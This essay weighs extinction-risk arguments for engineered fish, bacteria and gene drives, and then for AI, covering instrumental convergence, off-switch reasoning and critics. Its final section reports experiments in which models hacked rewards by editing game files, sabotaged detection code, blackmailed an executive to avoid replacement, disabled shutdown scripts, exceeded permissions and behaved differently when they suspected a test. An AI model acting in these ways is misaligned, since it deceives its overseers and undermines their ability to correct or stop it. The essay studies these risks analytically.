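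A simplified version of the sum shows why it works. While the gene is rare, the number of carriers multiplies in each generation by about

survival of carriers × (mating advantage of males + 1) ÷ 2

where the 1 represents females, which gain no advantage. Muir and Howard measured 30% lower survival in engineered young at three days of age, and credited large males with a fourfold mating advantage. The result is 0.7 × 5 ÷ 2 = 1.75, so the gene spreads quickly. Once almost every male carries it, the advantage disappears because all of them are large, but the lower survival remains. In their computer model the population died out in about 40 generations.

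The fourfold advantage was the weak point because Muir and Howard had inferred it from large wild males, not engineered ones, and the gene declines if the advantage falls below about 1.9. They also assumed a constant environment and no evolution in the rest of the fish's genes, though Muir cautioned that the natural world "is not nearly as orderly".

Devlin, Sundström and Leggatt (2015), in *Assessing Ecological and Evolutionary Consequences of Growth-Accelerated Genetically Engineered Fishes*, review the tests that followed. Howard's group found in 2004 that engineered medaka males had a mating advantage, although wild males changed their tactics to counter it. Other laboratories found no advantage or a disadvantage.

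In the most direct test, described in *Full life-cycle assessment of gene flow consistent with fitness differences*, Pennington, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2010) released 40 engineered medaka into each of six large tanks that held 477 wild ones and let them breed freely. After 19 months, five tanks had no engineered fish left, and the sixth had one. An earlier, shorter trial gave a less clear result, with the engineered share rising in two of six tanks. When wild and engineered males competed for a female, the wild males mated more often. For one engineered line, the wild male alone took part in 53% of matings, the engineered male alone in 27%, and both in the rest. The experiment had two flaws. A bacterial infection cut the numbers in every tank, including those with only wild fish, and the two kinds of medaka came from different stocks, so the added gene may not explain all of the difference.

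An experiment with carp under more natural conditions had a similar result. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2013), in *Transgenic Common Carp Do Not Have the Ability to Expand Populations*, put six engineered males, six of their ordinary brothers and six wild females in a pond, and later traced the parents of 1,138 young. Although the engineered males were larger, they had fertilised only about as many eggs as their brothers. Half of their young should have inherited the gene, but only 12% of the survivors had it. Because the engineered males had no mating advantage and the young that inherited the gene survived poorly, the gene should disappear.

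In zebrafish, wild males had the mating advantage instead. Muir, Howard and two colleagues followed fluorescent zebrafish in 18 populations for up to 15 generations. Females preferred the engineered males, but wild males drove them away and fathered 2.5 times as many young. The fluorescence gene disappeared from all but one population. Muir told Mongabay that evolution removes an engineered organism with reduced fitness. That is true by definition, but Magalhães replied that nobody can assume from a laboratory experiment that the fish would have reduced fitness in a Brazilian creek.

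The salmon that worried Posner are harder to test because they need an ocean. *Rearing in Seawater Mesocosms Improves the Spawning Performance* reports that engineered coho salmon raised in large seawater tanks spawned far less successfully than wild fish, but as well as non-engineered salmon from the same tanks. Captivity had caused much of the difference, so laboratory tests can easily make engineered fish seem weaker than they are. The test environment matters for young fish too. In *Early Life-History Consequences of Growth-Hormone Transgenesis in Rainbow Trout*, engineered trout fry matched their wild-type relatives in a hatchery, but grew less and died more often in artificial streams, even without predators. Devlin and colleagues suggest that moderately enhanced fish may be the most worrying, because extreme growth tends to deform or weaken the fish.

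The Trojan gene effect remains possible for some species, though no experiment has produced the extinction that the model predicted. Such an extinction would be limited to one interbreeding population of fish.

Producers can reduce the risk further by sterilising the fish. The AquAdvantage salmon, which US regulators approved for food in 2015, received an extra set of chromosomes for this purpose and grew in tanks on land. Devlin and colleagues report that the treatment sterilises more than 98% of fish, and 99.8% at best. If 100,000 fish escaped, 200 to 2,000 might be fertile. *Catfish Transgenesis and Gene Editing* adds that producers must keep fertile fish to breed from. The company behind the salmon stopped farming them in December 2024 for lack of money, which removed the main commercial source of this risk.

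### The bacterium that was said to threaten all plants

An engineered strain of *Klebsiella planticola*, a common soil bacterium, gained a reputation as a near miss for all life on land. Researchers altered the strain in the early 1990s to turn crop waste into alcohol, and farmers might have spread the leftover sludge, with live bacteria in it, as fertiliser. Michael Holmes, Elaine Ingham and colleagues at Oregon State University tested the risk by adding the strain to small containers of sandy soil with wheat seedlings. The wheat died, while seedlings in soil with the unaltered parent strain survived.

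In 2001 Ingham told a royal commission in New Zealand that releasing the bacterium could have wiped out the world's land plants. She reasoned that *Klebsiella* lives on the roots of plants almost everywhere and that the alcohol would kill the plants. Other scientists checked her evidence and found that she had cited a paper that did not exist, and that US regulators had never approved the field trial she described. The Green Party, which had called her as a witness, apologised to the commission.

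The laboratory result stands, and it was a good reason not to spread the sludge on fields. But it supports only the claim that a heavy dose of the bacterium can kill wheat in one kind of soil in a container. Holmes and Ingham did not test whether the strain could outcompete its wild relatives outdoors, where rain and air disperse alcohol and other microbes consume it. Making extra alcohol also uses food that the bacterium could otherwise use to grow. The extinction claim extended the container result to plants everywhere without evidence for the steps in between.

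### Taleb's ruin argument

The evidence so far concerns particular organisms. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that such evidence is beside the point. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and his co-authors begin with a gambler who goes broke and cannot return to the table. If each bet carries a chance p of ruin, the chance of ruin after n bets is

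1 − (1 − p)^n

If each bet carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the total chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 bets, 63% after 10,000 and more than 99% after 50,000. However small the risk per bet, the total approaches certainty as the bets continue. On this argument, the harm of total ruin is also infinite because it lasts for ever, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

Taleb and his co-authors apply this rule only to harm that can spread through a whole system. A nuclear accident is terrible but local, so they would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary risk management. They want severe limits on engineered crops because the crops reproduce and cross with wild plants, and because a few varieties cover much of the world's farmland. A good record so far doesn't reassure them, since surviving a round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. They say that promoting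 engineered crops as a remedy for hunger is like urging the poor to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and they blame hunger on bad policy, such as burning maize as fuel.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that the chance of ruin does not shrink towards zero as the bets continue. If the first bet carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 and each later one half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 2 in 10,000. More importantly, somebody has to show that p is above zero. Taleb and his co-authors show that engineered genes can spread widely, which is the third step at most. They do not show how the spread would destroy the food supply, and a gene can spread widely with little effect. They also raise possible harm to health, since people everywhere eat these crops. The 2016 review compared disease patterns in North America, where people have eaten them since the 1990s, with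 those in western Europe, where people rarely do, and found no difference that it could attribute to the crops. This does not exclude a small or slow effect, but it makes a universally lethal effect very hard to believe.

A reply in the environmental magazine Grist accepts that the fear is rational but objects that the rule would condemn all breeding. Any seed that can reproduce and evolve has some chance of causing a catastrophe, it argues, but people would starve if they planted none. Taleb and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that traditional breeding makes small changes that spread slowly, so a harmful variety dies out locally before it can do global damage. *New England Complex Systems Institute's Response to review by Trevor Charles re Precautionary Principle* adds that breeders change genes indirectly, by choosing among visible traits, whereas engineers target specific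 genes.

That distinction does not separate safe methods from dangerous ones. Since the 1930s breeders have produced more than 3,000 crop varieties with radiation or chemicals, which mutate many genes at random, and seed companies distribute conventional varieties as quickly as engineered ones. Under the Institute's definition, a precise edit that copies a natural mutation counts as engineering, but irradiating plants with gamma rays and selecting among them does not. Natural evolution has also been less safe than Taleb and his co-authors suggest. Grist cites the microbes that filled the air with oxygen some 2.5 billion years ago and poisoned much of the life then on Earth. Taleb and his co-authors are right to warn about uniform crops, as the maize blight of 1970 showed, but the warning applies to conventional crops too, and the likely result of such a crop failure is famine.

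### Gene drives in plants

The third step has looked easier since 2024 than it did when Posner wrote. A normal gene passes to half of a plant's offspring, so a gene that harms its carriers soon becomes rare. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to far more than half. Biologists had been building gene drives in insects for years, and in 2024 two teams, one in China and one in California, reported effective ones in thale cress, a small weed used in laboratories.

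The Chinese version works like a poison with its own antidote:

1. The drive makes molecular scissors (the gene-editing tool CRISPR) that cut a gene that pollen needs in order to germinate.
2. The drive also carries an altered copy of that gene, which the scissors cannot cut.
3. Pollen that inherits the drive can germinate. Most of the pollen without it cannot.

The drive reached 88–99% of the offspring over two generations. Suppose it is in 95% of the working pollen and the usual half of the egg cells, and that the surviving pollen fertilises as many seeds as the full amount would have. While the drive is rare, its carriers then multiply in each generation by

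(1 − cost to the carrier) × (0.95 + 0.5)

A gene that reduced its carriers' success by 30% would still spread, because 0.7 × 1.45 is slightly more than 1, so the second step of the path to extinction, a survival advantage, is no longer necessary. A drive could even carry a trait meant to shrink the population. Both teams propose using drives against weeds. A drive could make Palmer amaranth susceptible to glyphosate again, or reduce its numbers.

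A gene drive released in Palmer amaranth in a Georgia cotton field might spread to the deserts of the American Southwest and Mexico, where the plant is native, or into related amaranths that people grow for food. It would spread slowly, however. Even if it did not harm the plants carrying it, a drive in one plant in 1,000 would need at least 17 generations to reach half the population. That means at least 17 years for an annual weed, and longer if seeds lie dormant in the soil. A drive also depends on plants crossing with each other, so it would spread poorly in wheat and rice, which mostly fertilise themselves. The Chinese team chose thale cress partly because it also fertilises itself, which would limit the spread of an escaped drive. Even a drive that ruined maize would not affect other crops, and growers could replant maize from stored seed with a version of the target gene that the drive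 cannot cut.

Current rules address these risks unevenly. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture mainly considers whether an engineered plant is likely to be a pest that injures other plants. It stopped regulating the escaped bentgrass in 2017 on that basis, although the grass was still growing in Oregon's ditches. In 2020 the department exempted many engineered plants from review, but a federal court struck down the new rules in December 2024. European Union negotiators agreed in December 2025 to treat many gene-edited plants like conventional ones, but kept herbicide-tolerant plants under the stricter rules. In 2024 the countries in the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on moving modified organisms across borders, endorsed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. The United States has never joined the treaty.

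## Artificial intelligence: the argument for accidental extinction

Some researchers fear that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, unlike strangelets, bacteria or weeds, could plan, and that it might work against attempts to stop it even though nobody built it to do harm. They are mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at almost all intellectual work. In Posner's version of the argument, robots surpass their makers and turn on them, but in the version more common today, a machine causes harm by pursuing an ordinary goal too effectively.

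### Posner's argument

The extracts from Posner's book that MIRI published contain four steps:

1. Robots reach human intelligence, perhaps within decades.
2. They soon pass it.
3. They may then have as little use or regard for people as people have for chimpanzees.
4. Unless their makers program them carefully, they may turn on those makers. They need neither consciousness nor emotion to do so.

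The first step looked more doubtful in 2004 than it does now. According to Stone, Posner thought the obstacle was software, not hardware. Stone suspected that Posner was overestimating the difficulty, and cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected computers capable of reasoning by 2030 or 2040. Progress since then has favoured Stone's view, but it also depended on better hardware. Engineers made their largest gains by training software on huge amounts of data instead of writing every rule by hand, and this training takes far more computing power than anyone had in 2004.

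Posner took the second step from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote that a computer with human-level intelligence would "necessarily roar past it". Such a computer would already calculate faster than a person and could copy whatever it learned to other machines. It could also help design its successor, which could then help design the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965. These advantages make the second step plausible, but it is not inevitable, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

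Posner gave the argument little space because he thought such machines were decades away. Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a review on an investor's blog, regretted this and guessed that Posner, as an expert in law and economics, had little to offer on a mainly engineering problem.

### The argument from resources and survival

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. By an intelligent system he means one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. Several kinds of action would help a sufficiently capable chess robot:

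- **Staying switched on.** A robot that is off plays no chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding this, though some adults in his audiences had objected furiously.
- **Keeping its goal.** If someone changed the robot's goal to playing draughts, it would play less chess.
- **Improving itself.** A better algorithm would help in every later game.
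- **Acquiring resources.** *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the examples of computing power and money for chess books and tutors. The robot might also place copies of itself in different locations, so that losing one would matter less.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divides the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, one that a system pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent system's only final goal might therefore be to calculate the digits of pi. The thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, because Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a system might have that skill without being able to grasp moral facts.

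In a reply to Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) agreed that AI systems are not "automatically nice". But the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it does not show that developers are likely to produce a dangerous one.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent systems are likely to pursue them. Yudkowsky's example is a system that makes as many paperclips as it can. In the passage Caplan replied to, Yudkowsky explained that such a system would bear people no ill will but could turn the matter in their bodies into more paperclips.

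Bostrom qualifies this thesis. Collecting more resources may not be worth the effort for a system that cannot easily gather and use them. Rivals of similar power also complicate the reasoning, in ways that he says nobody fully understands. The argument is therefore strongest for a single system far ahead of any rival.

### Thirty-two paperclips

A system that makes as many paperclips as possible can always use more material, so it is unsurprising that it would keep acquiring it. Bostrom also considers a goal that sounds harmless, which is to make exactly 32 paperclips.

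Suppose the system always chooses the action that gives the highest probability that 32 good paperclips exist. It makes them, counts them, and is left with a 1 in 1,000 chance that something is wrong. Suppose also that each recount finds and corrects nine-tenths of the remaining errors. Then

increase in probability from recount number k = 0.9 × 10^−(k + 2)

The first recount adds 0.0009 and the fourth adds 0.0000009. The increases shrink but never reach zero. If recounting sacrifices nothing the system values, the system always has a reason to check again, and to obtain better sensors and more computers to do so.

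The same scale gives the AI a reason to disable its off switch. If there is a 10% chance that somebody will turn it off before it makes the paperclips, disabling the switch raises the probability of success from about 0.9 to about 0.999.

A programmer could end the endless recounting by subtracting one-millionth of a point for each recount. The system would then stop after three, because the fourth would add less than the penalty subtracted. But a penalty that small would not keep it from disabling its off switch, since doing so is worth about 100,000 times as much. The programmer would have to foresee that action and every other harmful shortcut, and set a large enough penalty for each.

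No company builds AI systems that calculate exactly like this, but the example shows that a system with a modest goal can still be dangerous if it maximises its chance of success regardless of the harm to others.

### Indifference instead of rebellion

Posner worried that machines might become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to be "bossed around by a dumber species". According to MIRI, the main difference in the newer argument is that Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not expect such a rebellion. Yudkowsky, quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, writes that people "evolved emotions to detect exploitation" and to resent it. An AI system has a different history, so it need not have these emotions, although one trained on human writing might imitate them.

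The New Atlantis takes Yudkowsky to mean that advanced machines would have no interest in wiping out the people around them. Machines that did not resent people would have one less motive for killing them, but would still have a use for the land and energy that people need.

Posner's robots become dangerous when they abandon the goals people gave them, whereas Bostrom's system becomes dangerous because it keeps its goal and resists correction. Keeping machines from becoming self-aware might prevent a rebellion, but it would not protect against a system that had the wrong goal without being self-aware.

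Some of Posner's other remarks fit the newer argument better than his fear of rebellion does. Careless programming can give a machine a bad goal without the machine ever rebelling. People have destroyed much of the chimpanzees' forest for timber and farmland, usually without wishing to harm the animals. But well over 100,000 chimpanzees still live in the wild, so the comparison supports a fear of losing control more than a fear of extinction. People would also survive two of the three outcomes Posner imagined when he wrote that superintelligent robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us" (quoted in Mises Daily's *Posner’s Catastrophes, and Ours*, 2006).

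According to Stone, Posner also argued that intelligent robots might be to humans what engineered salmon are to native salmon. Engineered salmon could displace their wild relatives without hating them, so this too is an argument about competition. The analogy is otherwise weak. Salmon compete with each other for the same food and mates, while robots would compete with people mainly for energy, materials and space. Robots would also need mines, factories and power stations to reproduce, whereas salmon breed without help. Engineered fish have often done worse than wild ones in realistic tests, so a trait that seems superior in theory may not be an advantage outside the laboratory.

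### In what sense would it be an accident?

If an AI system killed people because they were in its way, the killing might be part of its plan, but it would still be a scientific accident because no person intended it. Several kinds of mistake could lead to this.

Developers might specify the wrong objective. Omohundro imagines a chess robot whose goal is to maximize the number of wins recorded in a memory register. The easiest way is to change the number without playing. He compares this with rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and refused food. Changing the number is harmless in itself, but the robot would have a reason to stop anyone from resetting the register.

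Training can also produce a goal that nobody chose. Developers of modern AI systems mostly adjust billions of numerical settings until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing goals into a program. Two different goals can earn the same score during training and lead to different behaviour afterwards. A system that scores well when people approve of its answers might learn to help them, or it might learn to appear helpful. When a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, this is called misalignment. Nobody can find the error by reading the program, because the system learned the goal during training.

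An organization can also make an ordinary mistake, such as releasing a system before testing it or giving it access to the wrong computers. In 2019, a typing error at the AI company OpenAI reversed the scoring used to train a language model, which learned overnight to write obscene text.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates misalignment and organizational failure from harmful human use and competition between developers. If somebody orders a system to kill people and it obeys, that is misuse. A disaster that a company did not want is still an accident, even if competition hurried the company into releasing a system it considered risky.

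Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a gradual route, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer regain control. This route has no single trigger, so it is more like climate change than an accelerator disaster and falls outside Posner's class.

### A process that adapts

A strangelet would absorb nuclei according to fixed physical laws and could not respond to a plan to stop it. Omohundro argues that an intelligent system "will treat any barriers as problems to solve". If engineers gave a system an aversion to changing its own code, it might build a second system without the aversion, or run new code on top of the old. Bacteria also get around barriers, but through chance mutations that spread once a drug is in use. A system that can plan might prepare for a barrier before anyone puts it up.

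This makes evidence of safety harder to obtain. A capable AI system might search for gaps in its developers' reasoning. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not face that problem when they calculated whether the atmosphere could burn, although they may have left out a reaction. There is also no natural evidence comparable to that from cosmic rays, because nature has never produced superintelligent machines.

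A record of safe operation is also weaker evidence of future safety for a planning system than for an accelerator, where one gold collision is much like the next. Bostrom warns that a system might cooperate while doing so served its goal, then suddenly change its behaviour if it expected to achieve that goal better by destroying humanity. Years of good behaviour would be consistent with either a safe system or a dangerous one that had not yet had an opportunity to act.

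The risk from AI is in some ways easier to manage than the risk from strangelets. Developers have a great deal of influence over what an AI system does, whereas nobody can choose a strangelet's charge. Developers can also examine the system's internal workings, run it thousands of times in artificial situations and use other systems to monitor it.

### Do AI systems have stable goals?

The argument assumes that an AI system pursues a goal consistently enough to protect that goal. Many systems seem to lack such a goal. A language model can write a poem for one person and check a contract for another, and it does not obviously keep pursuing either task after finishing it.

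Omohundro expects a system's goals to become more consistent because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving in circles without ever being better off. He argues that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies wherever doing so took few enough resources. Bostrom is more cautious about the related claim that a system would correct inconsistent beliefs about probability. A bookmaker can exploit someone with such beliefs, but a system that expects to meet no such bookmaker has little reason to correct them. The same objection weakens Omohundro's argument about preferences.

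The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, tested the convergence thesis by supposing that a system's desires were picked at random. He found that a rational system would still tend to keep those desires, leave less to chance and keep more options open. He found no similar tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that his results only weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

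Real AI systems get their goals through training rather than at random, which makes the danger more likely in some ways and less likely in others. Companies train AI agents to complete long tasks, and they have a commercial reason to make them persistent, because an agent that lost its aim halfway through would be useless. But they also train their agents to accept correction.

Some goals even give a system a reason to leave its off switch alone. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed one in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a system aims to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance of costing 10 points. It has three choices:

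- If it acts at once, the average result is (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2 points.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it waits, and the person switches it off whenever the action would be bad, the average is (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6 points.

Here the off switch helps the system achieve its own goal. It helps less if the person often misjudges, and not at all if the system is certain that it knows best. Nobody has shown how to train a powerful system to have such a goal reliably. Still, the example is an exception to the claim that almost any goal leads a system to resist being switched off, and developers can aim for it.

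These objections make a dangerous goal less certain, but not unlikely enough to ignore. Even a system whose goals change could cause a disaster if it pursued the wrong goal for long enough.

### Does superhuman ability bring power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say the argument for accidental extinction confuses intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, people owe their power over nature more to tools and accumulated knowledge than to their brains alone, and AI is another tool they can use. They also expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, because organizations take decades to change and are especially cautious where mistakes can kill. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people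 to act against their own interests.

They are right that thinking alone is not enough. A system might design a better factory in an hour, but somebody would still have to build it. Experiments also take time, and some facts about the world cannot be worked out from existing data.

An AI system could act in the world without a body by sending instructions to machines and paying or persuading people to act for it. It also would not need to be superhuman at everything. A system that could do years of engineering research in weeks might gain power even if it predicted elections no better than a good pollster. Much would depend on how much access people gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to limit each system to the permissions it needs, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. These precautions are sensible, but companies will face steady pressure to relax them, because a company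 that gives its systems more freedom may work faster than its rivals.

AI's dependence on people is a more serious obstacle to extinction. Computers need electricity, spare parts and new chips, which require large industries with human workers. A system that killed those workers too early would soon stop running. The resource-and-survival argument itself implies that a competent system would avoid this. It would first have to replace human workers with machines across mining, manufacturing, energy and transport. That would take time, and people would see it happening, although they might welcome it as economic progress.

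### Would developers notice and correct faults in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the paperclip story with a simpler example. If a robot were told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and took the instruction too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would put such a machine in charge of anything important. AI systems have to work reliably on small tasks before people trust them with large ones, so faults should come to light while they are still easy to fix.

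Most technologies became safer this way, and it is a good answer to Yudkowsky's example if the system only takes its instructions too literally. It is a weaker answer if the system understands what its developers want but has a different goal. Tests remove systems that visibly misbehave, but leave both those that always behave well and those that behave well only while being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems may deceive their testers, but regard this as an engineering problem to work on during development and after release. That is reasonable as long as each deception is discovered before it does irreversible damage.

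Sienicki and Sienicki express the worry as a gap:

gap = what AI systems can do that matters − people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them

If the first quantity grows faster than the second, the gap widens. They stress that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so nobody can calculate the gap. It might widen and still leave enough of a margin, or already be unsafe even if it is steady.

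Institutions can also fail to act when the evidence is in front of them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), cite the Titanic and Chernobyl. In a passage quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, they write that people have trouble believing in an unthinkable disaster even after it has begun. The two cases are good evidence of that kind of failure, but they don't show that trial and error would come too late, because shipbuilders and reactor engineers survived to learn from both. Whether AI developers would get a second chance depends on how much power the system had gained by the time of the first serious failure.

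### Would the disaster reach extinction?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the research organization RAND considered three physical routes by which AI might kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate alteration of the climate. They did not try to estimate how likely AI was to turn against people. They could neither show that AI would definitely pose an extinction threat by any of these routes nor rule it out.

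They found that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because people are numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity, for example, would leave about 800,000 survivors. To finish the job, an AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over important physical systems
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance
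- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid detection

RAND's researchers also thought that such a threat would probably develop slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

The first item on the list conflicts with the argument from resources and survival, in which extinction can happen without any system aiming for it. If killing everyone takes a long, deliberate campaign, indifference alone will not do it. Bostrom could reply that a system might treat people as a threat to its goal and kill them as an intermediate step, or that it might use so much of the planet's land and energy that people could no longer live there. People have driven many species to extinction in the second way, by clearing their habitat without hunting down the last survivors.

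The second reply is the better answer to RAND, because hiding in a remote place would not protect anyone from a process that changed the whole planet. But this reply applies only to a system that had already built a self-sustaining industry and expanded it worldwide without anyone stopping it. A system with a narrower goal or fewer resources might leave much of the Earth alone. A system with even a slight regard for people might spare some of them, since doing so would use very few of its resources.

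Sienicki and Sienicki add that a full argument for extinction has to explain why people could not intervene, adapt or survive somewhere, and that excellent performance on an intellectual task does not explain this. They also treat permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, as a separate outcome. It would include the zoos and enslavement Posner describes, and it is easier to argue for than extinction because the system would not have to reach every survivor.

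## Artificial intelligence: the evidence

When Posner wrote, the argument for accidental extinction by AI rested almost entirely on reasoning about machines nobody had built. Researchers can now check parts of it against real systems. They have strong evidence of growing capability and of unintended goals, some of it from accidents at the leading companies. They have much less evidence for the later steps, in which a system takes power from people and then kills everyone.

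### Capability

Posner thought that human-level machines were decades away, but AI took only two decades to reach that level in some of the hardest intellectual work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

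Much of the recent progress has come from agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its estimate for the best model of March 2025 was about one hour. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it was about 14.5 hours, with a plausible range of 6 to 98. By late 2026 the strongest agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Agents can also work in large groups. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

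An AI system that resisted control would probably need to break into computers, so skill at doing this matters more to the accident argument than skill at mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

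These results make Posner's first step, machines with human-level intelligence, far easier to accept than it was in 2004. They are weaker evidence about whether such machines could gain power. Developers can train a system on millions of attempts at writing proofs or programs because a computer can score each one automatically, but they can't do the same for running a mining industry or outmanoeuvring a government. The examples also don't show that AI could do without human workers.

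### Reward hacking

Developers train AI systems by scoring their work, and a system can learn to score well without doing the task. A coding agent might alter the tests that check its program instead of fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. Omohundro's chess robot, which changed its record of wins instead of playing, was imaginary, but in February 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported very similar behavior in real models. Its researchers told language models to win against a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%, typically by editing the file that recorded the position.

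In June 2025, METR found reward hacking in more ordinary tests. OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a broader set. One likely reason is that o3 could read the scoring program in the research tasks. METR also asked the model ten times whether such a shortcut was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. o3 could apparently tell what the user wanted and still took the shortcut, which counts against the reassuring story about a robot that takes its shopping instructions too literally.

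Reward hacking would matter less if it stayed within the tasks where a model learned it. A team at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025):

1. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests.
2. They trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where those methods would work.
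3. The model learned to cheat.
4. They then tested it in situations that had nothing to do with passing programming tests.

When the researchers asked the model to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, although nobody had rewarded it for sabotage. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

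This is good evidence that a small flaw in scoring can lead to a broader goal that nobody chose. It is weak evidence of how often that happens, because the team supplied the knowledge of cheating and picked tasks that allowed it.

### Do artificial tests provoke the behaviour?

The same complaint applies more strongly to a well-known experiment on blackmail. In June 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one version, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. In a control version, with no planned replacement and no conflict over goals, the models did not use blackmail.

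The researchers had shown the model the secret and left it few other ways to avoid being replaced. They acknowledged that the scenario was contrived, and a model trained on novels might simply have continued the story. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test, which counts against that explanation. But the researchers did not control what the model wrote, so the comparison may reflect other differences between the runs.

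Experiments on shutdown bear more directly on the argument from resources and survival. Palisade gave models simple sums and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. The model o3 disabled the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. They added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority over finishing the task, and the resistance disappeared in every model they tested. Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and found that some still interfered despite explicit instructions, though the rate varied greatly with the wording.

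The models' behaviour can fairly be read as an attempt to finish the sums rather than to survive. This is not very reassuring, because Omohundro's argument does not assume a wish to survive. However, it suggests that clear instructions can prevent much of the behaviour in today's systems.

Newer models do much better on tests like these. After an accident in July 2026 involving the company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic reported a similar improvement in November 2026, according to the news site Help Net Security. Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials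 or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

Both results may be misleading because the model may have suspected that it was being tested. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to write that it might be in a test. In a separate trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a pre-release version considered that possibility in 96% of cases. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its score can be very misleading. Suppose that it suspects a test in 90 of 100 scenarios and breaks no rules in those, but breaks the rules in 3 of the other 10. Testers would measure a rule-breaking rate of 3%, but the rate in real work, where the model suspected nothing, would be 30%. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but the score alone cannot rule it out.

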